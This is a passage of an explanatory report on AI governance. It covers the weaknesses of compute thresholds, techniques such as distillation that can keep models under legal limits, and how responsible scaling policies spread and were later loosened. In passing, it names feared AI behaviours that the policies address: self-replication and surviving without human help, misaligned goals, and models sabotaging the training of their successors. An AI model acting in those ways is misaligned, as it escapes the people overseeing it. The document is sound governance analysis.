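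Inference compute causes a different problem because it is used after training. A model can reason at length before it answers, or generate many answers from which a program selects the best. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* estimates that 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can replace a roughly hundredfold increase in training compute. Within limits, a model trained with 10^23 operations could therefore match one trained with 10^25 if its operator used the extra inference compute on each answer. In mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times the usual inference compute can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

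*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers the growing use of inference compute a threat to the whole threshold approach, but a limited one. Performance eventually stops improving unless researchers find better ways to use the computation, so running a GPT-4-level model with 100,000 times the inference compute might waste most of it. Adding inference to the threshold would be difficult because the total would then depend on how people use the model. The paper suggests keeping the threshold of 10^26 and adding a lower one for some systems below it.

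Other improvements need hardly any training compute. Hooker lists tools, access to a search system, and longer inputs, which let a user supply whole books or sensitive biological data along with a question. Any of these can make a model more dangerous without pushing it over a compute threshold.

In distillation, developers train a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. The EU Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but a distilled model can still fall below the Act's threshold. Suppose a teacher with 405 billion parameters generates 1 trillion tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, that takes 8.1 × 10^23 operations. Training a student with 8 billion parameters on those tokens takes another 4.8 × 10^22. The total is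 less than a tenth of the EU threshold, even though training the teacher may have taken 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

Heim and Koessler suggest considering such improvements when testing a model, not when measuring its compute. They advised evaluators to add fine-tuning and other enhancements before measuring what a model can do. This works for models above the threshold, but nobody has to test the ones below it. Heim and Koessler also acknowledged that the main training run might become less important, though they expected any such change to be gradual. GPT-5, which appeared a year after their revised paper, shows that a leading developer's newest model may no longer come from its largest training run, although one case doesn't show that compute has stopped tracking capability.

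### A growing number of models

A fixed threshold covers more models every year because developers keep using more compute. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many, in three steps:

1. They projected that the total compute available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year.
2. They assigned 40% of it to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
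3. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest one used 90% of it.

The growth rate in the first step combines an estimate of 3.4-fold growth, from a forecast of chip supply and use, with one of 6.3-fold, from the historical record of training compute. Kumar and Manning gave the lower figure three times the weight of the higher one and called this weighting subjective. They then ran their model 1,000 times with varied assumptions. The table shows the median number of AI models released by the end of each year, with 90% intervals in brackets.

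| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Actual counts were rising quickly when the forecast came out. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* found about 20 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024 and none above 10^26. Kumar and Manning cited Epoch AI figures showing about 30 models above 10^25 and 2 above 10^26 by April 2025. Developers had released six of the 30 in the previous two months. At that pace, the total would have reached about 55 by the end of 2025, above the forecast's median but within its interval.

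Kumar and Manning tested their forecasting model on 2020–2023, and every observed count fell within its 90% intervals. They called this considerable evidence for the forecasts, but it is weaker than they suggest because they had fitted the model to data that included those years. Their prediction of 23 AI models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024 came close to Epoch AI's count of 24, though they had set the size of that year's largest model to match the record.

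Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method and got similar results. It projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one, and over 200 by 2030. The two forecasts are not fully independent, because both rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models. That database omits many smaller models, and developers often don't disclose their compute. To find undisclosed models above 10^25, Epoch AI looks for models that score at least as high on tests as the lowest-scoring model known to exceed that threshold, so its count partly relies on the assumption that capability rises with compute.

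Neither forecast gives the number of models a law would cover. Some models never reach the European market, and when Kumar and Manning wrote in April 2025, it was still unclear whether the AI Act would count image and video generators as general-purpose models. Kumar and Manning also left out companies that modify someone else's model, and the law may treat some of those companies as developers.

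One remedy is to define the threshold relative to the largest existing model. Kumar and Manning found that a rule covering models within a factor of ten of the largest would include a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. Hooker similarly proposed that regulators examine the top 5–10% of models on an index combining compute with other measures. She compared this to the EU's poverty line, which is set at 60% of median income and so moves as incomes change. A moving threshold keeps the regulator's workload steady, but a dangerous model drops out of scope once rivals have trained much larger ones, even though it is no safer. Kumar and Manning noted that the choice between a fixed and a relative threshold depends on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from being near the frontier.

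As more models exceed a fixed threshold, regulators who want to cover fewer of them have a reason to raise it. Efficiency gains give those who worry about capable small models a reason to lower it. Heim and Koessler listed reasons for both changes and didn't claim to know which would prevail.

### Use and reach

Training compute is a weak indicator of who will use a model or for what. Hooker pointed out that a threshold treats two models with equal compute alike, even if only one has had safety training. Many products also combine several models, none of which may be large, and she found no guidance on whether to add up their compute. Cohere also argued that compute is a weak indicator of how a model will be deployed. It contrasted compute with infant birth weight, for which doctors have good evidence linking a threshold to later harm.

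Heim and Koessler agreed with much of this. They thought that most AI rules should not depend on compute. Rules on discrimination in hiring, for example, should apply to the hiring system, and copyright rules should apply to every general-purpose model. They also suggested combining compute with the number of users to find the most widely used models. The AI Act already regulates high-risk uses separately, and the Commission can consider the number of users when it designates a model below the threshold. The objection is therefore an argument against using compute to measure all AI risk, which the EU never did.

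### Legal loopholes

Pistillo and Villalobos, in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examined ways to stay under a threshold without giving up much capability. They recommended a correction for each:

| Technique | What the developer does | Proposed correction |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains a model below the threshold further | Count it when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute |
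| Model reuse | Trains a new model with help from an existing one | Assume a saving of up to tenfold |
| Model expansion | Enlarges a trained model instead of starting again | Assume a saving of 20–76% |
| Extra inference | Spends more compute on each answer | Include inference compute in the calculation |

They warned that their figures came from experiments not designed to measure such savings. The corrections would also make compute harder to calculate, and ease of calculation was one of the main reasons for choosing it.

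Hooker found further gaps in the definitions. The US threshold for biology applied to models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data, so a developer could too easily avoid it by keeping such data below half of the total, and would then face only the general threshold, which was 1,000 times as high. Galactica-120B could already work with biological sequences, though it was not trained mainly on them. The biological threshold was apparently also too low, since xTrimoPGLM exceeded it about sixfold without seeming much riskier than earlier models.

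She also asked how to count a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of its parameters for each token, and an "ensemble", which combines several separately trained models. Regulators can settle such questions with clearer definitions, but they will find it harder to track a model that passes from one developer to the next, with each adding some training and publishing a new version.

Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a newsletter article, argued that thresholds give companies another reason to find ways to use less compute. The cost of chips already gave them a strong reason, so the additional effect may be small. In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, the law firm Fenwick doubted that distillation would reliably evade the EU rule, because the AI Act also allows officials to classify a model by its performance on benchmarks.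 The US order had no such alternative, so distillation would have worked better as a way around it.

### The repeal of Executive Order 14110

Lawmakers and officials have since changed several of these rules. The largest change, President Trump's revocation of the US order, had little to do with the technical debate. He revoked it on his first day in office, in an order that rescinded dozens of his predecessor's directives. Three days later he signed another order describing earlier AI policies as barriers to American innovation. A White House fact sheet said the Biden order's requirements were unnecessarily burdensome and would stifle private companies.

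These reasons concern the burden of regulation, and none depends on how well compute tracks risk. The Republican Party had promised the repeal in its July 2024 platform, saying that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI. Trump also withdrew the whole order, including many parts unrelated to compute, so a better threshold would almost certainly not have prevented the repeal.

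### State laws

California came close to adopting its own threshold in 2024. Senate Bill 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It would also have covered versions of those models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Starting in 2027, an agency could have updated the compute figures.

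An earlier draft dealt with efficiency more directly. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, the May 2024 version would have covered models expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, so smaller training runs would have come into scope as methods improved. The legislature replaced this test with the fixed figure and the cost requirement, which were simpler to apply.

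With its $100 million cost requirement, the bill would have covered fewer models than with a compute threshold alone, and the gap would have widened as chips improved. Heim and Koessler put the price of 10^26 operations at $70 million, so a developer could use about 1.4 × 10^26 operations before spending $100 million. They also cited an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years.

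Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he asked whether the law should look at cost and computation or "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. Both points resemble Hooker's. Major technology companies had also lobbied against the bill, so the technical argument may not have decided the veto.

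Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and they published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. They considered training compute the most attractive of the cost-based measures, but advised lawmakers to combine it with others and to keep thresholds adaptable. This was close to Heim and Koessler's position. A year to the day after his veto, Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, which uses the same compute threshold of 10^26 operations. The new law's duties were lighter, mainly publishing safety frameworks and reporting incidents.

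SB 53 partly addressed two of the objections. It counts the compute a developer uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes toward the threshold, along with the original training compute, which settles a question the US order had left open. It also requires a state department to recommend each year, starting by 2027, whether to update the definitions, though the legislature must approve any change. The law does not count inference compute, so a developer can improve a smaller model by using more compute at inference without reaching the threshold.

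The law reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. This protects small companies as compute becomes cheaper and keeps the number of regulated companies low even if the number of models grows. But revenue is a poor measure of a model's reach, since a company with little income could release a free model that millions of people download. And a small but dangerous model from a rich company would still fall below the compute threshold.

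The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 went further on distillation. It covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the process cost more than $5 million in compute, which directly addressed the loophole that Pistillo and Villalobos had described. It identified large developers by their spending on compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, including the $500 million revenue test. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois' SB 315 also adds a revenue test.

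The revenue tests have a political use as well as a technical one, since they reassure start-ups that a bill isn't aimed at them. They do more to address the complaint about burdens on small developers than to address any objection about risk.

### The EU's guidelines and the unchanged threshold

The European Commission kept its compute threshold for systemic risk and clarified how to apply it. Its guidelines of July 2025 explain which computation counts towards the total. They also treat 10^23 operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose, if it can generate text, speech, images or video. Meeting this test brings a model under the Act's basic duties, but not those for systemic risk.

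Under the guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model generally becomes the provider of a new model if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For the model of 3.8 × 10^25 operations in the earlier example, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25. Few companies would reach this limit, since fine-tuning usually takes a tiny fraction of the original compute. Pistillo and Villalobos recommended a limit of 15% for the US, which is less than half the EU limit. The Commission gave businesses a clear rule, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists cheap fine-tuning among the weaknesses of compute governance.

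The EU had not changed its threshold for systemic risk by July 2026, although the Commission's Joint Research Centre has studied the subject. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would have cut the number of covered models from about 30 to 2 in April 2025, and would bring the EU into line with California. It would also remove the presumption of systemic risk from models between the current threshold and 10^26, at a time when developers are finding ways to get more capability from less training.

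## How responsible scaling policies spread from a proposal to an industry norm

A regulator can use a compute threshold to decide which models to examine, but the threshold doesn't determine what a developer should do if the examination finds something dangerous. Under METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies (RSPs), published on 26 September 2023, a company would decide this in advance by naming the capabilities it wasn't ready to handle and promising to stop there until it had better safeguards. Eight months later, three leading developers had such policies and 16 companies had promised to publish one, but evidence that the policies reduce risk accumulated far more slowly.

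### METR's proposal

METR wanted every RSP to cover five components. The table applies them to the proposal's first example, a model that could help people develop biological weapons.

| Component | Question for the developer | Bioweapons example |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Which capabilities would make further scaling unsafe? | With the model's help, most people with a life-sciences degree could do what now takes a specialised PhD |
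| Protections | Which safeguards would contain the risk? | No user can get the model to help with weapons, and no malicious actor can steal its weights |
| Evaluation | Which tests would catch early warning signs? | Regular tests of the model's ability to help develop bioweapons |
| Response | Will the developer pause if its safeguards aren't ready? | No release, or no further models of this kind, until they are |
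| Accountability | How can others check that the developer keeps its word? | Outsiders can verify that it ran the tests and acted on the results |

The limit in the first row paraphrases METR's sample wording, which Siméon Campos, a critic of the idea, quoted in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023).

As an if-then commitment, the example requires a developer to have both protections in place if a model reaches the limit. A developer that can't stop people from getting help with weapons must not deploy the model, even to its own staff. One that can't protect the weights must secure them as well as it can and build no more models with such abilities until its security improves. A developer with both protections working may continue, because METR expected the same knowledge of biology to be very useful in medicine and didn't want to ban such models outright.

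METR used "scaling" for any increase in capability, including gains from fine-tuning, better prompts and new tools. A responsible scaling policy could therefore cover improvements that a training-compute threshold misses. For the most extreme capabilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction or to automate AI research, METR thought a company might have to commit to an indefinite pause.

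The proposal was meant to suit both people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it was too early to worry. Both groups could accept a pause that depended on test results, if the tests were accurate. But the science of testing was so new that METR couldn't promise accuracy, and a dangerous ability that the tests missed would trigger no safeguards.

METR's suggested escape clause was meant for cases where incautious rivals rushed ahead. A company could use it only if it thought its rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other ways of stopping them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe. It would also have to keep working with governments towards limits on every developer, including itself.

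METR edited its September text on 26 October in response to readers who feared that people would see RSPs as a good substitute for regulation or for an immediate global pause, if one could be achieved. METR added to the opening that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and it toned down several claims. It replaced its description of RSPs as "a pragmatic middle ground" with the phrase "broad appeal". It had also written that an RSP should reliably signal that a developer "will in fact identify" the point at which scaling becomes too dangerous, and it changed this to say that an RSP "should ideally" signal how likely the developer was to do so.

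The proposal gave no estimate of how much an RSP would reduce risk. Anthropic's policy was only a week old, so METR had no track record of RSPs to draw on. METR hoped regulators could later build on the companies' experience.

### Anthropic's version 1.0

Anthropic (2023) thanked METR for "substantial advice and collaboration", which explains how the company adopted the idea a week before METR published it. Its policy covered catastrophic risks, in which an AI model directly causes harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US biosafety levels for laboratories handling dangerous organisms.

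| Level | Capabilities | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously no risk of catastrophe, as with a chess program | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be useful in practice | Security against opportunistic attackers; training the model to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | A substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or low-level autonomy | Security that non-state attackers are unlikely to defeat; thorough expert testing before release |
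| ASL-4 and above | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

Anthropic placed its then-current model, Claude 2, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 for autonomy if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. The misuse threshold was vaguer, as Anthropic was still working with biosecurity experts to decide which abilities would count and acknowledged disagreements about how an attack might happen.

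The company wrote that the scheme implied a commitment to pause scaling or delay releases whenever its models advanced faster than its ability to comply with the safeguards. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Anthropic planned to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as extra computation, to avoid passing a threshold unnoticed. It aimed to design tests that a model would fail at one-sixth of the effective compute at which it became dangerous. For example, if models began to fail at 1 unit and became dangerous at 6, a model tested at 0.99 units would pass and next be tested at 3.96, past the warning point but still below the dangerous level. The calculation depends on knowing roughly where the danger begins, and Anthropic admitted that nobody could yet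 establish an upper limit on what such a model can do.

If a test gave a warning before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. The next step depended on what it found:

- If the test had been too cautious and the model posed no such risk, the company would write new tests, update the policy and continue.
- If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the company had defined that level and put its security measures in place.
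- If the model had already passed the threshold, staff would lock down the weights and senior managers would consider deleting them.

The first of these options made Anthropic the judge of its own tests. A company facing a costly pause has an incentive to conclude that a warning was a false alarm. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* later listed this kind of incentive among the justifications for replacing the policy.

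Anthropic's policy was more specific about existing models than about the ones that worried the company most. It left ASL-4 undefined because Anthropic expected any early definition to go out of date, but the company promised to write one before training an ASL-3 model. In the meantime, it guessed that an ASL-4 model might be the main source of national security risk in an area such as cyberattacks, or might be able to replicate indefinitely in the real world unless people made a focused effort to stop it.

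Anthropic's board had to approve changes to the policy, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic also reserved the right to loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It would do so only in consultation with governments. This exception was narrower than METR's, which didn't require the rival to be a clearly bad actor.

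When Anthropic adopted its responsible scaling policy, it had already tested a model similar to Claude 2 for biological risks and, with METR's parent organisation, for autonomy. Both evaluations placed the model below ASL-3. They showed that the company could run such tests, but not that the tests would detect a dangerous model or that the company would stop if they did.

### The argument among safety researchers

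Much of the debate took place in October 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. Participants disagreed about whether Anthropic's policy, which hardly any of them claimed was sufficient, would lead to better ones.

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, argued in a post that RSPs were "pauses done right" (title listed in LessWrong's *Responsible Scaling Policies*, 2023). He reasoned that people who want a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, so they should ask companies and governments to adopt that condition. He also expected companies to give up hypothetical future profits more readily than present ones. Once most companies had made promises, he thought, governments could impose the same rules on the rest.

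Hubinger acknowledged a large gap in his plan. Researchers could test whether a model was able to do something dangerous, but they had no reliable way to test whether a highly capable model would do it. He wanted companies to state this openly in their policies and to stop scaling when models became that capable, until researchers understood the inner workings of models well enough to develop such a test.

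Paul Christiano, whom METR credited with much of the intellectual content of responsible scaling policies (RSPs), thought a very good RSP might reduce risk tenfold. He thought the thresholds in Anthropic's policy were well over 90% likely to trigger before an irreversible catastrophe. But he called its tests rough and wanted independent oversight of changes to the policy. He also thought a competent government would regulate AI immediately, and that a durable, enforced global pause would reduce risk further. He supported RSPs because he expected them to give regulators working examples and make serious precautions seem more legitimate.

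Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, would have preferred a worldwide pause if everyone had shared his views. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend) between 10% and 90% if developers built sufficiently advanced AI soon. Since most people didn't share his views, he valued responsible scaling policies as a compromise that people with very different estimates of the risk could accept. He conceded that governments might mistake the policies for a complete solution.

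All three defenders had ties to the policies. Hubinger worked at Anthropic, Christiano had helped develop the idea, and Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president. Karnofsky had also worked with METR to develop and pitch RSPs, as he later wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Their arguments don't depend on those ties, but their estimates of how well the policies would work were personal judgements that readers had no data to check.

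Campos, who had been helping to write AI standards in European and international bodies, thought that RSPs left out the first step of ordinary risk management. In other dangerous industries, an organisation first decides how much risk is acceptable, then identifies what could go wrong, estimates the probability and severity of each event, and reduces the risks to the acceptable level. The US nuclear regulator, for example, requires reactor designs to keep the chance of core damage below about one in 10,000 a year. RSPs began with capabilities and never specified an acceptable probability of disaster.

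Campos illustrated the problem with Anthropic's statement that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to survive on its own in the real world. That could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. If the model did survive, outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had managed the risk badly or been unlucky. Campos had asked some forecasters and safety researchers he knew for the annual probability that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction, and reported answers from above 1% up to 5%. He didn't say how many people he had asked, and they had no more data than Anthropic did, so their estimates are weak evidence of the actual risk. But they support his point that an independent group should make such estimates and publish its methods.

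His comparison with other industries also has limits. He acknowledged that engineers understand a reactor far better than anyone understands a large language model, and a precise probability might only hide the uncertainty. He replied that nuclear engineers faced a similar shortage of data in the 1970s and learned to estimate risks by trying. He also admitted that specialists considered the existing international standards weak.

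Campos objected to METR's escape clause, which he called the "white knight clause" because it would let a company race ahead on the grounds that it was more responsible than its rivals. Every leading developer already believed something like this about itself, so he thought the clause would cancel the commitment just when it mattered. He credited Anthropic with adopting only a weaker version.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted that Anthropic's policy would ever force a pause, because its conditions for training an ASL-3 model were mostly security measures that the company could carry out whenever it chose. Hubinger answered that if a model approached ASL-3 before Anthropic had finished those measures, the company would have to pause until it had. A prediction market that grew out of the exchange at one point gave a 35% chance of a pause of at least a month.

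Habryka discussed the policies with Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, in *What’s up with “Responsible Scaling Policies”?* (2023). Both disliked the name because "responsible scaling" implies that a company can scale responsibly and should normally continue. Habryka preferred "Conditional Pause Commitments", in which companies would state only when they would stop and when they would resume. Greenblatt agreed that this term was better, though it left out the safeguards. Overall, he favoured the policies more than Habryka did. He thought a fivefold reduction in risk might be achievable, and that written rules would make it easier for employees to object or blow the whistle.

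Habryka and Greenblatt described version 1.0 of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy as an IOU, because the company had postponed decisions about the most dangerous models. They estimated a chance of about 60% that Anthropic would publish ASL-4 tests and some specific safeguards within two years, assuming no model reached ASL-3 first. Habryka feared that otherwise Anthropic would have gained safety researchers' support with a promise it never kept. By the start of 2025, the company still hadn't set out its requirements for ASL-4.

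Other critics worried about the burden of proof. If governments copied RSPs, a company might be free to continue until somebody showed that its model was dangerous, whereas in most high-risk industries the company must first show that its product is safe. One reply was that a good RSP would put the burden on the company by requiring a high-quality safety argument before each risky step, such as further scaling. Under Anthropic's policy, that argument was that tests had placed the model below ASL-3, so its strength depended on the quality of the tests.

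Most of these disagreements depended on a prediction about politics that neither side could settle in 2023. A defender who replied to Campos agreed that the policies were insufficient, but expected governments to have many more chances to regulate as AI grew in economic importance. Campos thought there was too little time and that companies would persuade governments to enact the weak version.

### Adoption by other companies

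Governments took up the idea before most companies did. METR's proposal cited discussions of responsible scaling by a California state senator and Michelle Donelan, the UK's technology secretary. For its AI summit in November 2023, the British government then asked leading developers to describe their safety policies. Anthropic welcomed the government's support for such policies in its response, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, and said it would like all frontier developers to adopt them.

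OpenAI told the summit that it preferred the term "Risk-Informed Development Policy", because capabilities can jump without much increase in scale. In December 2023 it published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which rated models' risk from low to critical for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would release only models rated medium or lower after safeguards, and would stop developing any that remained critical. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, with "critical capability levels" in place of ASLs, and planned to have it working by early 2025.

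The policies were still largely untested by then. No company had announced that a model had reached a threshold requiring much stronger protection, so outsiders hadn't seen how a developer would behave when its commitments became hard to keep. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had to rely on the same arguments Anthropic had used eight months earlier.

At the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, along with developers from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, defining the level at which a severe risk became intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

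This promise was close to what METR had asked for and had no explicit escape clause. But the commitments were voluntary, and the companies set their own thresholds. The deadline gave them a reason to write a policy, though not necessarily a strict one. *The current state of RSPs*, written a little over a year after the idea appeared, still counted only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as having something like an RSP, with several other companies due to publish by February.

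By early 2026, twelve companies had published frameworks. By that count, at least four of the original Seoul signatories had not. The number also doesn't measure quality, because a company can meet the norm with a document that sets vague thresholds and never requires a pause. The spread of the policies supports METR's prediction that several developers would adopt them. It is much weaker evidence for METR's claim that wide adoption would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe, because METR was referring to high-quality policies.

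Somewhat better evidence came in May 2025, when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for a new model, Claude Opus 4. It hadn't established that the model needed them, but could no longer rule it out. This fits what Karnofsky later described as his first goal for RSPs, to make companies work urgently on safeguards. He thought falling short had to be embarrassing for this to work, but the promises didn't have to be ironclad. The episode suggests that the policy affected Anthropic's priorities, although the company might have improved its security anyway, and nobody measured how much the risk fell.

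### Framework duties in law

In 2025, lawmakers began to make the norm a legal requirement. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. In it, the company must explain how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, and protects the model's weights. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar requirement from 2027.

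The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign its safety chapter to write a framework and give it to the European Commission's AI Office. They need to publish only a summary, and only where this helps assess or reduce systemic risks. Signing is optional, but the code has more legal significance than the Seoul commitments because companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act's binding duties.

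These laws partly support the defenders' prediction that voluntary policies would make regulation easier. Lawmakers had existing documents to work from and could ask companies to publish what several already published. But the rules fall well short of the regulation Hubinger had in mind, in which governments would set the tests and forbid companies to continue until they passed. By 2026 he thought RSPs were extremely unlikely to become that kind of regulation.

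SB 53 lets companies choose their own thresholds and doesn't require them to promise a pause. It does fix one weakness of voluntary policies, because a company that ignores its published framework can now face a penalty. A company may still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

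## How and why the responsible scaling policies were loosened

Anthropic revised its responsible scaling policy seven times between October 2024 and May 2026. Three revisions loosened its obligations. Version 2.0 widened the escape clause, version 2.2 narrowed the security standard, and version 3.0 dropped the promise to pause. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also reserved the right to do less if their rivals did less.

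### A broader escape clause in version 2.0

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. Under version 2.0, which took effect on 15 October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards without an emergency if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds and lacked "equivalent" safeguards. Anthropic would then invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the risk. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund point out in an analysis for GovAI that the clause was in a footnote and made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle.

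With such a clause, the company could weaken its safeguards without breaking its own rules. In *ryan greenblatt's shortform*, Greenblatt wrote that he did not expect clear-cut, deliberate violations of the policy's procedures. He also noted that the policy let Anthropic cite other developers' worse precautions.

Anthropic also reviewed its first year under the policy and found a few lapses, which it published with the new version. It had finished its latest round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area, the tests weren't designed to establish the sixfold margin in effective compute that version 1.0 called for, because existing techniques couldn't predict such a margin with confidence. Anthropic thought none of these lapses had made its models appreciably less safe. In the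 new policy, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work, and acknowledged the problem with the margin.

The late tests hardly matter compared with the missing safety margin, which was supposed to keep a model from becoming dangerous between one test and the next. Within a year, Anthropic had found that nobody could calculate this margin reliably.

### Changes at three companies in 2025

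Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025 to present some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on what other developers did. OpenAI added a similar provision to its Preparedness Framework in April, saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. All three companies that had led the adoption of such policies had therefore made them partly conditional on their rivals' actions ten months before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

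Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy, dated 31 March 2025, mainly added detail. It introduced a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction. It also divided the threshold for AI research into two levels, one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatically speeding up AI progress.

Version 2.2 followed on 14 May and changed one footnote. The ASL-3 security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning people working for a government who had access to Anthropic's systems. The new footnote excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders, so the company no longer had to be able to stop a skilled employee from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but it activated the ASL-3 safeguards that same month, so it narrowed the standard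 at about the time it first had to comply.

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that staff had disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought that even technical employees with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the company was aiming for less, and the new footnote adopted their interpretation. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was more critical. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he listed among the policy's failures that Anthropic had changed the requirements somewhat when they were inconvenient.

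### Version 3.0

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It separated the measures it would take regardless of what its competitors did from those it recommended for the entire industry. The table compares version 3.0's main provisions with those of version 2.2.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied promise to stop training or deployment if safeguards could not keep risk acceptable | Dropped |
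| Protecting weights from state attackers | Anthropic's own duty at higher capability levels | Recommendation for the industry |
| Lower threshold for AI research | A model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | Dropped |
| Upper threshold for AI research | A model that could dramatically speed up AI progress | Kept, as a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
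| ASL-3 safeguards | In force | Kept, whatever rivals do |
| Risk Reports | None | Every three to six months |
| Frontier Safety Roadmap | None | Public but non-binding safety goals |

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could lower them if competitors did less. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor whose safeguards prove more effective, if it can do so at a similar cost. Without giving a reason, it removed radiological and nuclear risks and all references to cyber operations from its policy. It also added a category for models that could sabotage the training or deployment of their successors.

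The timing of one deletion looks suspicious. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the lower threshold for AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to make an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them.

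The deletion may have been convenient, but the plan to restructure the policy was older than Opus 4.6. Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, and Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, recalled early discussion among staff that January. Anthropic had also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 before the deletion, so it had not avoided the subject.

A Risk Report describes what Anthropic's models can do, how they might cause harm and which safeguards are in place. It covers all public models, and internal ones if they pose significant extra risk. It must assess both the overall risk and the company's marginal contribution to it. If other developers' models already created a 10% chance of a catastrophe and a new Anthropic model would raise it to 11%, the overall risk would be 11% and the marginal risk one percentage point. Anthropic could cite the smaller figure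 as a reason to go ahead, but its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would then have to approve the report.

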